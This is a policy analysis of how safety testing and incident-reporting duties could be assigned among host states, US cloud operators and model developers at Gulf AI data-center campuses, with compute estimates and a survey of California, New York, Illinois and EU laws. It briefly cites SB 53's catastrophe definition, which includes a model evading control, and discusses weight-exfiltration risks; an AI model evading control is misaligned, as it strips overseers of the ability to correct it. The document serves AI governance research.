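# Who should bear AI safety duties in foreign data centers: host governments, US cloud operators or model developers

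## Foreign AI campuses, the parties involved and the duties at issue

An AI campus is a site of one or more large data centers built mainly to train or run AI models. Most of the largest are in the United States, but since 2025 some of the most ambitious plans have been for sites in the Gulf using American chips. Control of such a site is often split. A company tied to the local government owns the buildings and sometimes the chips, an American cloud company runs the machines, and an American AI developer rents them. If a model trained there proves dangerous or is stolen, each party could argue that another was responsible for detecting and reporting the problem. No agreement the governments have published specifies which party is responsible.

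### What happens on a campus, and what a license controls

To train a model, a developer passes enormous amounts of data through thousands of chips for weeks or months and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. To run the trained model, which engineers call inference, someone loads the files containing those weights onto chips and lets users send requests. The same building can do both. Inference works best close to users, because distance adds delay, while a training run can sit almost anywhere, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out. The difference that matters for safety is that training creates a model nobody has examined yet, whereas a site used only for inference may hold copies of a model that its developer tested months earlier on another continent. The two uses overlap,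 however, because developers also use inference for research on their next models, which Brookings counts as part of frontier development.

The industry measures campuses by electrical power. The campus planned in Abu Dhabi would draw 5 gigawatts, and at full capacity it could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, estimated that 5 gigawatts would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips (*Trump AI diplomacy*, The National, May 2025). That is 2 kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment, so 100,000 chips need about 200 megawatts. The UAE's ambassador in Washington announced a first stage of 200 megawatts for 2026 in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025).

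A site with 100,000 B200 chips can perform 10^26 training operations in about two weeks. Some laws use that number as the threshold for frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones. Each B200 can perform roughly 2.2 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. At 40 percent of that peak, which is an ordinary result, the whole cluster performs about 9 × 10^19 operations a second.

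The chips reach a foreign campus under either an export license or an exemption from one. A license is US government permission to ship controlled goods to a foreign recipient. Its legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods with both commercial and military uses, according to a brief from the House Republican Policy Committee. After delivery, sending the chips to a third country or handing them to another user in the same country can also require permission. A July 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), now exempts the UAE government and a short list of approved companies from the license requirement.

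Washington can tighten this control quickly. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that in mid-November 2026 the US moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centers. By November 26, The National had published *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). But unless the government attaches conditions, a license limits only where the chips may go and who may use them, not what the resulting model can do.

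### Who is on the site

The example campus is an invented site with 100,000 chips. The host state is the country where it is located. The chips belong to a host-state company, meaning a firm that the host state or its ruling circle owns or controls, such as G42 in the UAE or Humain in Saudi Arabia. A US cloud operator, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle, runs the computing cluster and rents out its capacity. Official texts often call such companies hyperscalers. Two tenants rent capacity on the campus. One is a US model developer, the organization that trains a model and decides on its release. The other is a host-state company training its own model.

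Al Otaiba listed six parties to Stargate UAE, the first project on the Abu Dhabi campus: G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. One company can also fill several roles. Google, for example, trains frontier models and rents computing to others.

The host state and the home state both have some claim to regulate a foreign AI campus. The host state has local police, courts and inspectors, and it can cut the power. The home state is the country whose law governs the operator or developer as a company, here usually the United States. It can fine the parent company and question its executives, but its officials need the host's consent to enter the campus.

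### The two duties

Safety testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behavior, and its safeguards for weaknesses, before and during use. Suppose the American tenant on the example campus finishes training a model. Before release, biology specialists might test how much a version with its refusals removed can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. They would then try to get the same help from the version meant for the public, which has its refusals in place. A model can give dangerous help in the first test and refuse in the second, and public safety then depends entirely on the safeguards holding and on nobody stealing the weights. Whoever runs these tests needs deep access to the model, which owning the building does not provide.

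An incident report is a notice to an authority, due by a deadline, that a model or its security has failed in a way that caused or could cause serious harm. If an engineer on the example campus discovers that a very large file has left the storage system that holds the American tenant's model weights, somebody should tell a government within hours or days what data left, when, and whether the leak has stopped.

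Events will not always fit that definition neatly. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East. Brookings describes structural damage, interrupted power, and water damage from the fire suppression systems. This was not a model failure, but if a similar strike disabled the locks and access controls protecting a set of frontier weights, it would be a security failure that incident reports are meant to cover. The operator would probably be the first to know that the controls were down, while the tenant might be the only one who knew what was on the drives. If a rule requires serious incidents to be reported but doesn't name a duty-bearer, the party legally answerable if no report is made, each may wait for the other to report.

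### How the question arose

The Biden administration planned a rule to ration advanced chips worldwide. Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy, both then at the Carnegie Endowment, describe its limits in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (2025). A foreign company that met strict security standards could have bought computing power equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by 2027. A trusted US company could have placed up to 7 percent of its total computing power in any one of a broad group of countries, including the Gulf states. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025 and negotiated with governments one at a time.

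The first campus was the UAE's 5-gigawatt project, which the UAE and US presidents unveiled in Abu Dhabi that month. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced that G42 would build it and operate it "in partnership with several US companies". In the same release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centers. Those are different arrangements, and anyone assigning duties to "the operator" will have to find out which one holds. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports that sources told Reuters the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

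The published terms cover investment and keeping American technology away from China and other rivals. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE will invest in, build or finance US data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. The UAE also promised to align its national security regulations further with those of the United States and to prevent diversion, meaning the leakage of chips or technology to forbidden users. The Commerce Department adds that both governments will improve the checks on who rents the computing power, which they reserve for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. These checks identify the customer but do not test whether the customer's model can help someone build a weapon.

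The closest thing to a safety clause is the phrase "other efforts to responsibly deploy AI infrastructure" in the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), which does not define those efforts. The same statement promised a joint working group within 30 days to implement the framework and monitor progress, and that group could take up safety.

The Saudi agreement on AI, a memorandum, came half a year later, in November, although people often date it to the same tour. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025), from May, lists business deals, such as $20 billion from the Saudi firm DataVolt for data centers and energy infrastructure in the United States, but no AI agreement between the governments. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy describe a chip deal that month whose first phase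 would let Humain buy 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025), the November memorandum gives the kingdom access to leading American systems and protects US technology from foreign influence. A State Department list in MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025) includes chips, applications, infrastructure, national capabilities and investment. The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) remarked that the lofty wording could leave the impression of agreements to make agreements. But around the same time, the Commerce Department approved up to 70,000 chips for two companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to the House Republican Policy Committee.

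No published term in either set of agreements requires anyone to test a model or report an incident. Most of the texts remain unpublished, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of Carnegie expected at the time, so a private clause is possible. It would be surprising, though, because even the deals' critics focused publicly on other issues. Senator Chuck Schumer and seven other Democrats asked for guardrails on human rights and on technology passing to Russia and China, The National reported. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's list of sensible conditions includes regular reports to Washington on where the chips are and how well the sites protect them, but no model tests. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, did identify significant gaps in governance frameworks and oversight.

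The focus on chips leaves a gap in safety, because model weights are files that a thief can copy while every chip stays where the license says it should be. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defended the deals by pointing out that AI hardware is bulky and "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase". This is a fair point about server racks, but it doesn't apply to model weights.

### Three ways to judge an assignment

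A duty is enforceable only if someone can both detect a breach and punish it. Washington can punish a US cloud operator severely, but the operator may have nothing to report because, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy concede, US companies have limited visibility into how customers use their chips. A host state can send inspectors at any time, but if the firm at fault belongs to the state's ruling circle, the government would have to punish its own members. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider the threat of withholding future licenses the strongest American tool, because AI chips need replacing after only three to five years.

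Sovereignty objections concern both what a host state could fairly refuse and what it could refuse in practice, which may differ. A host state has a fair complaint if American inspectors want to read its ministries' data because that data is on the same cluster as a frontier model. Its complaint is much weaker if an American developer tells Washington about a failure in the developer's own model. What the host can refuse in practice depends on its leverage, which Brookings warns could grow as more of the American AI industry comes to depend on sites abroad. Sovereignty objections can also be made against the host, since local law may compel companies on the campus to disclose data or change how they operate.

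Accountability gaps are models, sites or events that no one is responsible for. On the example campus, a duty that binds only US developers doesn't cover the model that the host-state company is training in the next hall. A duty on US cloud operators would cover that hall, but not a second campus across the road that the host-state company runs by itself. Even on a site where every party has duties, no one may be responsible for an event if the contract between operator and tenant doesn't make clear who monitors the storage system.

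### Who wants to bind whom

US officials have mostly trusted American operators. Lutnick wrote that Washington would authorize advanced data centers abroad only if they "operate with US government-approved Data Centre operators and cloud service providers". According to The National, his examples were Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud arm. Several of those companies also develop frontier models, so the policy groups together operators and developers, which a safety law would need to distinguish. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy take a more careful position, preferring joint ventures or American subsidiaries where a few companies get very large shipments, because officials then know that a US company is "ultimately on the hook". Both approaches rely on the operator mainly to stop diversion and misuse of the technology, and none of their proponents has said that it should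 test models.

Some researchers who study the governance of computing power would give the same cloud companies more duties, making them intermediaries between governments and AI developers, somewhat as banks are in enforcing rules against money laundering. A provider would verify its customers, detect very large training runs, report them to the authorities, and cut off any customer that breaks the rules.

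Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have put the main duties on the developer, reasoning that it knows its model best and decides whether to release it. These duties depend little on who owns the building that houses the chips. They are therefore easier to apply to an American developer renting space in Abu Dhabi than to a local tenant that never offers its model in any of those three places.

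Some proposals would certify whole countries. An international body would check whether a country regulates its AI industry to an agreed standard, and its member countries would deny chips or market access to those that fail. The host government would write the rules for the campus and enforce them itself, including against companies it owns.

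## How to establish who owns, runs and uses a campus

Applying any of these proposals to a real site requires knowing which company does what there. Announcements rarely help because they tend to list the partners but not their roles. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, for example, names the same partners that Al Otaiba listed but doesn't describe what any of them will do.

An investigator can fill in most of what is missing by asking who owns the land and buildings, who owns the chips, who runs the cloud software, who rents the capacity, and whose staff can reach the machines and the model files. These questions are best asked in that order, because buildings change hands slowly and their ownership is on public record, while a company can give an engineer access to a storage system in a minute without telling anyone outside.

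### The five questions

The owner of the land and buildings controls the doors, the guards and the power supply, so inspectors will need its cooperation. Land registers, building permits and grid contracts usually identify it. The map should record registered companies rather than brands, which can mislead. In Abu Dhabi, the builder is Khazna, a G42 company. But the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* lists only Group 42 Holding, with its unit G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 as local firms that may receive advanced chips without a license.

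The owner of the chips usually appears in the purchase and export papers, and often in a loan agreement too. The owner has the right to move or sell the machines when a lease ends, but may not have a password to them.

Cloud software divides a cluster among its users, starts their jobs, stores their files and keeps logs. Whoever administers it can cut a tenant off, and can see, for example, that a tenant has kept 60,000 chips busy for three weeks, which suggests a large training run. But some tenants rent bare machines and install their own software. The company that calls itself the operator may then see little beyond electricity use and network traffic. The service contract should show which arrangement applies.

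To establish who uses a campus, a researcher needs to begin with the tenant named on the lease and follow the contracts down to the organization whose engineers start the training runs.

Staff can have physical access to machines, access to model files, or both. A technician who replaces failed drives can steal one, but can't read the tenant's files if the tenant encrypted them and keeps the keys elsewhere. An administrator in another country may be able to copy the same files without entering the building. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) notes that finished weights fit into a few terabytes, and recommends monitoring and slowing any channel through which they could leave. A 2-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, and almost two days at 100 megabits per second. The list of people with access should therefore include anyone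 who can change the limit on transfer speed.

### Real campuses in late 2026

CSET compared control of four Gulf projects in October 2025. The table below adds a South Korean site and updates the comparison to early December 2026, except for the Microsoft–G42 column, which gives the position in October 2025.

| | Microsoft–G42 (UAE) | Stargate UAE | AWS–Humain AI Zone (Saudi Arabia) | Nvidia–Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Naver (South Korea) |
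|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | G42 | G42, through Khazna | Undisclosed | Humain | Naver |
| Chips | Unclear; approved for a site Microsoft runs | Probably G42 | Undisclosed | Humain | Unclear; three investors |
| Cloud software | Microsoft | Probably Oracle, OpenAI or both | AWS | Humain | Naver, on Nvidia's platform |
| Tenants | G42, on Microsoft's cloud | OpenAI | Customers of AWS and Humain | xAI, an unnamed US customer, Humain's own cloud | Korean and US AI companies |
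| Staff with access | Microsoft in the cloud, G42 in the building | US firms in the systems, G42 in the building | AWS in the cloud; building unclear | Humain; xAI's access unclear | Naver |
| Status and power | Chip exports approved September 2024 | First 200 MW built, not yet in service | Up to 50 MW due by 2028 | 14 MW due from late 2026, 70 MW in 2027 | 55 MW at first, 200 MW planned by 2028 |
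| Number of chips | Unclear | About 100,000 in the first 200 MW | Up to 150,000 in the 2025 plan | 18,000 in the first order; 27,000 in the October 2026 plan | Unclear |

The entries on staff are mostly inferences from the roles above them, because the companies have published little about which areas staff may enter. Microsoft has said it considered a "vault-within-a-vault" that would physically and electronically separate the advanced chips and model weights from the rest of the data center. Microsoft and G42 are also each other's customers, since Microsoft runs its cloud inside G42's data centers and G42 runs its applications on that cloud. A security contract binds both companies.

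Stargate UAE has changed a lot since CSET wrote that Washington had not yet authorized its chips. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna has finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and begun commissioning, the testing done before customers move in. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, adds that the company is about to deliver a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, another emirate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which uses satellite images and company statements to track the site, put the campus's operating capacity at zero on November 18 and projects one gigawatt for January 2028.

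CSET expected that gigawatt to hold around 100,000 chips, which looks too low. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 chips would fill only the first 200 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that this first stage has the equivalent of 253,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. That is also about 100,000 new chips, since each does the work of two and a half H100s.

Epoch AI lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. The operator is less certain. CSET expected American firms such as OpenAI and Oracle to run the core AI systems, but it described the details as pending. G42's role as landlord is more certain. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), so a UAE inspector at the campus would be inspecting his company.

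Announcements about the AI Zone in Riyadh differ on who will operate it. According to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025), the two companies will together provide, deploy and manage up to 150,000 AI chips. In the version TechAfrica News (2025) carried, AWS alone deploys and manages them. The campus's size is also uncertain. In August 2026 Amazon promised up to 50 megawatts by 2028, but 150,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each would need 300. Even if some are Amazon's own Trainium chips, which draw less power, 50 megawatts must be either a first stage or a smaller plan. The AI Zone is also easy to confuse with the ordinary Saudi cloud region that AWS plans to open in December 2026, a separate $5.3 billion project.

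The planned use of the Nvidia–Humain sites in Saudi Arabia changed during 2025. Humain was to own and run the sites, and Saudi officials at first described the initial 18,000 chips as a sovereign asset for training national models. RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* reported that construction had begun in Riyadh and Dammam, with 100 megawatts planned for each. In November 2025, Humain made Elon Musk's xAI its partner in launching the 18,000-chip cluster, which would now help train xAI's Grok models. The two companies also plan a 500-megawatt data center, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025).

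In October 2026 Humain announced a further 84 megawatts of AI capacity, of which 50 would go to an American customer. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name the customer, but EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate its share of the chips. The customer would take 50 of the 70 megawatts in a phase with roughly 21,000 chips, so about 15,000 chips, more than half of the 27,000 in the whole expansion. The customer could be a model developer or another cloud company, and a safety rule might treat the two very differently. The agreement isn't final.

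South Korea, by contrast, has a binding AI law, the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. NVIDIA (2026) announced that it would work with Naver, a large Korean internet company, and the investment firm Brookfield to expand Naver's AI cluster in Sejong. Naver provides both the building and the cloud service there, so the Korean authorities can apply their own law to both. It is less clear who would own the chips, since under a joint investment the owner could be Naver, an investor or a new company that the partners own together.

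### The plan for 500,000 chips a year

CSET reports that the preliminary 2025 plan would have sent the UAE up to 500,000 chips a year, with about 100,000 for systems that G42 owned and operated and about 400,000 for American firms building there, such as Microsoft and Oracle. A safety duty on US operators alone would not have covered G42's fifth of the chips.

The duty would have left out a fifth of the chips. In the first year, that would have been 100,000 chips, an entire frontier cluster that could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks. If the plan had lasted three years, the duty would have left out 300,000 chips.

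The gap might have been smaller in practice. Patel and colleagues expected American cloud companies to use some of G42's chips as well, and a duty on US operators covers any cluster that an American company runs, even if G42 owns it. Stargate UAE may be an example. Epoch AI cites reports that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 advanced chips a year, about as many as the first two buildings will hold. The duty would cover only the chips that Oracle runs.

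The first approvals were much smaller than the plan. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved 70,000 chips for Humain and G42 together, the two companies SceneNow names. In a July 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the department's export control office, moved the UAE into a more favorable group of countries. Eight American companies, along with the UAE government, G42 and Core42, can now bring advanced chips into the UAE without individual licenses. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* lists the eight as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) consider it unclear what the United States got in return.

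The rule also makes it harder to establish who owns, runs and uses a campus. An export license application names the buyer and the end user, but the largest importers in the UAE no longer need to file one. With no license to grant, officials also have no routine occasion to decide how many chips G42 should get compared with American firms, so someone has to count the chips on site.

The list of exempt American companies includes model developers, so OpenAI or xAI could bring in its own chips and run them without a separate cloud company. In that case, a duty on cloud operators might bind nobody on the site. The map of who owns, runs and uses the campus will need review by April 6, 2027, when the exemption for G42 and Core42 expires unless the bureau acts.

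### The example campus

The example campus is in a Gulf state and draws 200 megawatts. A host-state company owns the land, the buildings and the 100,000 chips. The American developer rents 75,000 of the chips, and the other 25,000 go to the host-state tenant, a sister company of the owner. The US cloud operator administers the cloud software for both tenants.

At the B200 speed assumed earlier, the American developer's share performs 10^26 operations in about 18 days. The sister company needs about 53 days, so even this much smaller customer can train a model above the threshold in less than two months.

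Of the five questions, staff access needs the longest answer here. The landlord's guards, electricians and repair technicians have physical access to every rack. The US operator's administrators, some of whom work from the United States, control the network, storage and logs for both tenants. The American developer encrypts its stored weights and keeps the keys, so those administrators could notice a 2-terabyte file leaving but couldn't open it. The other tenant, the host-state sister company, has left its keys with the operator, so American administrators can read its model. The host government may well object when it learns this.

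Encrypting the drives may not stop the operator from reading the American developer's model weights, because a chip normally needs them in readable form in its memory to run the model. Some chips have a mode that shields this memory from the operator, and whoever is mapping the campus should find out whether the developer has turned it on.

A law that placed duties on "the company that controls the campus" would be little use here, because the landlord controls physical access and the power supply, the operator controls the cluster, and each tenant controls its own model.

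### How a map goes wrong

The company that owns the chips may not be the one that runs them, though people often assume it is. They are different companies if the purchase papers name one and the other's employees hold the administrator accounts. Impossible totals can also reveal the mistake. If G42 counts 100,000 chips at a 200-megawatt site as part of its fleet and Oracle counts the same chips as part of its capacity, the combined 200,000 will be more than the site can power. David Sacks, the White House adviser, suggested sending someone to count the server racks. This is a good way to find out whether the chips are still there, but it doesn't show who controls them.

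Subleasing is harder to see. Nebius, a Dutch company, has signed a preliminary agreement with Humain and DataVolt to take up to 50 megawatts at a planned campus on the Red Sea, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. That is half of the site's first phase. Nebius rents AI computing to others, so the organization training a model there may be two or three contracts away from the landlord. A duty on US cloud operators wouldn't bind Nebius, because it isn't American.

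A similar chain could form in Riyadh, where Humain is joining an AWS program for companies that resell AWS services. AWS might then know Humain as the account holder but know much less about the customer using the services.

Billing records and user accounts can reveal subleasing. A tenant may rent far more capacity than its own engineers could plausibly use, or a company that appears in no lease may be paying the bills. Identity checks don't always catch an intermediary. Patel and colleagues describe how Huawei obtained most of the silicon for its AI chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another company's orders.

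Owners also change. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that the oil company Aramco holds 49 percent of Humain, which press releases still describe only as a company of the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Because the Saudi state controls both shareholders, Aramco's stake matters less than a foreign investor's would, but it could still affect who appoints the board and who pays a fine. Company registers and loan documents record such changes, often well before press releases do.

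Tenants can change faster than owners. A map of the Nvidia–Humain project made in October 2025 would have shown no American developer and would have been out of date within weeks. Every answer on a map therefore needs a date.

CSET uses the word "drift" for when a deployment licensed by the US government grows or changes in small steps until it operates beyond meaningful American oversight. In CSET's example, a Gulf operator starts with 100,000 licensed chips and adds a few thousand more, then extra power and cooling, then another building. Each step seems to comply with the rules, and none prompts a new review of the whole site.

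Suppose the example campus adds 8,000 chips every quarter. Each addition is only 8 percent of the original number, but after three years the site has 196,000 chips, almost twice what officials reviewed. An official who compares each addition only with the previous one will never notice how much the total has grown. A better rule would require a new review whenever the total passes, say, 125 percent of the number last reviewed, which would happen in the fourth quarter on the example campus.

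Power is the best early sign of a campus's eventual size, because grid connections take years to build and are difficult to hide. According to Nexithon Technologies, Humain signed two loans in November 2026. One pays for chips that need about 25 megawatts, and the other for substations and power lines that could support 1 gigawatt, forty times as much. There is nothing improper about the gap, since utilities often build ahead of demand, but the grid capacity gives a reviewer a good idea of how far the site might grow. Construction tenders can also show room for expansion. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) describes a contract with an option to double the facility to 200 megawatts.

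Power figures won't show whether an owner has replaced old chips with better ones. In Epoch AI's projections for Stargate UAE, each megawatt supports about 60 percent more computing in 2028 than in December 2026, because later buildings get newer chips. An owner who made the same upgrade in an existing hall could gain a similar amount without using more power. Only an inventory of how many chips of each model are installed would reveal the change.

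Computing capacity can also grow through new sites. After Iran's attacks, the UAE began revising its plan for a single 5-gigawatt campus and will now probably build a network of data centers across the country, four people told Reuters in a report carried by The Straits Times. Spreading out makes sense as protection against missiles, but if a rule requires a new review only when a single site passes 150,000 chips, one company could run ten sites of 100,000 chips each without triggering a review. To prevent this, the rule would have to count all the chips a company owns or runs in the country.

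## Placing the duties on the model developer

The model developer is the only company on a foreign AI campus that already has legal duties to manage the most serious risks of a frontier model. These duties come from the laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, none of which exempts a model because it was trained abroad. An American company that trains in Abu Dhabi therefore has much the same duties as one that trains in Texas. A host-state company may have none if it has no offices or customers in those three US states or the EU.

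### What the laws require

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 for the main safety duties |
| Revenue needed for the full duties | Above $500 million a year, including affiliates | Same | Same | None |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each release, report incidents | Same, plus registration | Same, plus registration and a yearly outside audit | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents, secure it |
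| Link to the territory | None stated | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same test for registration, none stated for other duties | Model placed on the EU market |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

California's SB 53 was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Developers with enough revenue are "large" frontier developers and have the full set of duties.

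A large developer must publish a framework describing how it looks for and addresses capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

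SB 53 doesn't list any tests. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly explains that developers only have to say whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A separate clause makes it illegal for a large developer not to follow its own framework, so the law requires only the tests that the developer has promised to run. If the American tenant on the example campus has promised to test every new model for help with making pathogens, it must also test any model it trains there.

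New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026). Its text, *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), adds a requirement that large developers register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, which would include any host-government fund with a stake that large.

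Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois became the first state to require outside audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, describes the three state laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The paper calls mandated transparency the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. Its description of the laws is accurate, although the Illinois audits go beyond transparency. For a foreign campus, the larger differences are in who and what the laws cover.

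All three laws also require frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue to report incidents, but the clauses that set fines for failing to report mention only large developers. A well-funded start-up could therefore spend billions on chips at the example campus, earn very little, conceal an incident and face no fine for it under these laws.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from another Washington think tank, compares the American laws with the EU AI Act. The EU act requires some paperwork from developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10^23 operations. Its main safety duties start at 10^25, a tenth of the American threshold. The host-state tenant on the example campus, with its 25,000 chips, would pass 10^25 in a little over five days. EU officials can also apply the main duties to a smaller model they consider risky enough. Unlike the American laws, the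 EU act directly requires developers to evaluate their models, although they may do so themselves.

### Why training in Abu Dhabi changes little

SB 53 contains no clause on territory and no mention of where training takes place. California courts generally presume that a state law doesn't govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. This presumption shouldn't help a developer based in San Francisco avoid the law, because SB 53 mostly regulates office work done at headquarters, such as publishing a framework and sending reports. But it could help a company that has no staff or customers in California.

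New York's law is more explicit. It covers only models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A model trained in Abu Dhabi is still covered if any part of its development happens in New York or if anyone deploys or runs it there. Few American developers would give up their New York customers to avoid filing a report.

Illinois applies the same test to registration. Its duties to publish a framework, hire an auditor and report incidents have no territorial clause, so they raise the same question as California's.

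The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. European officials therefore have a contact in the EU even if the developer is in California and its chips are in the Gulf.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as nationwide. This is convincing for American developers, wherever they train their models. But the argument assumes that the developer wants American customers, so it doesn't extend to developers that don't.

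Training abroad makes some of the duties harder to perform. Illinois lets a developer require auditors to read sensitive material on the developer's premises. If the records were at the example campus, the auditor might need a visa and the landlord's permission to enter the site. The developer can avoid this by keeping its test records in the United States.

Protecting the weights is harder because they must be on the campus while the chips use them. The developer's framework must describe how it secures unreleased weights. On the example campus, the developer can promise encryption on its own, but it can promise good locks only if the landlord has agreed to provide them.

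### Which tenants escape

Both tenants on the example campus have enough chips to pass 10^26 operations within two months. If the American tenant earns more than $500 million a year and sells its models in all four jurisdictions, all four laws will cover it once the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

If the host-state tenant offers its finished model only to ministries and companies at home, New York's law excludes the model by its terms, and the EU act doesn't apply because the company has placed nothing on the EU market. The California and Illinois laws are less clear, since a "person" who trains a frontier model could be anywhere. But a state attorney general would struggle to sue a company with no presence in the state over a training run in the Gulf.

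The revenue test would probably not exclude Humain. All three state laws count the revenue of affiliates, meaning any person that controls the company, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. Humain would easily pass because Aramco and the Saudi sovereign wealth fund own it.

State ownership might also let a developer avoid these duties. New York and Illinois define a person as an individual, a company or "any other nongovernmental organization". A commercial firm like Humain looks like a company, but its lawyers could argue that a state-owned firm isn't nongovernmental. A research institute that is part of the government would have a stronger argument.

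A host-state company loses much of this protection if it publishes its model. Under the American laws, making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it. A Gulf company that posted a frontier model's weights on a public website would almost certainly be deploying the model in New York and placing it on the EU market. It would have fewer duties if it kept the model secret and gave it only to its own government, even though that would not be safer.

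Whether these laws cover a developer from a third country depends on its customers and its own government. If an Indian start-up rented 25,000 chips on the campus and served only Indian customers, it would escape all four laws, as the host-state tenant does. A French developer with customers in the EU must follow the EU act wherever it trains. A Chinese tenant might also escape the safety laws, though US export controls are now meant to keep it off the campus.

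### Whether Gulf models are frontier models

The best-known Gulf models are far below the American threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B with open weights in 2023. It has 180 billion weights and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. That is about 4 percent of the American threshold and less than half the European one.

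K2 Think, which an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released in 2025, also has open weights. It is a retrained version of Qwen2.5-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba trained using roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Alibaba therefore did most of the computing behind K2 Think.

Humain's chat service started with ALLaM 34B, an Arabic-focused model with 34 billion weights. A model of that size would have to be trained on about 490 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, 140 times as many as Falcon 180B used. Humain could not plausibly have used that much text.

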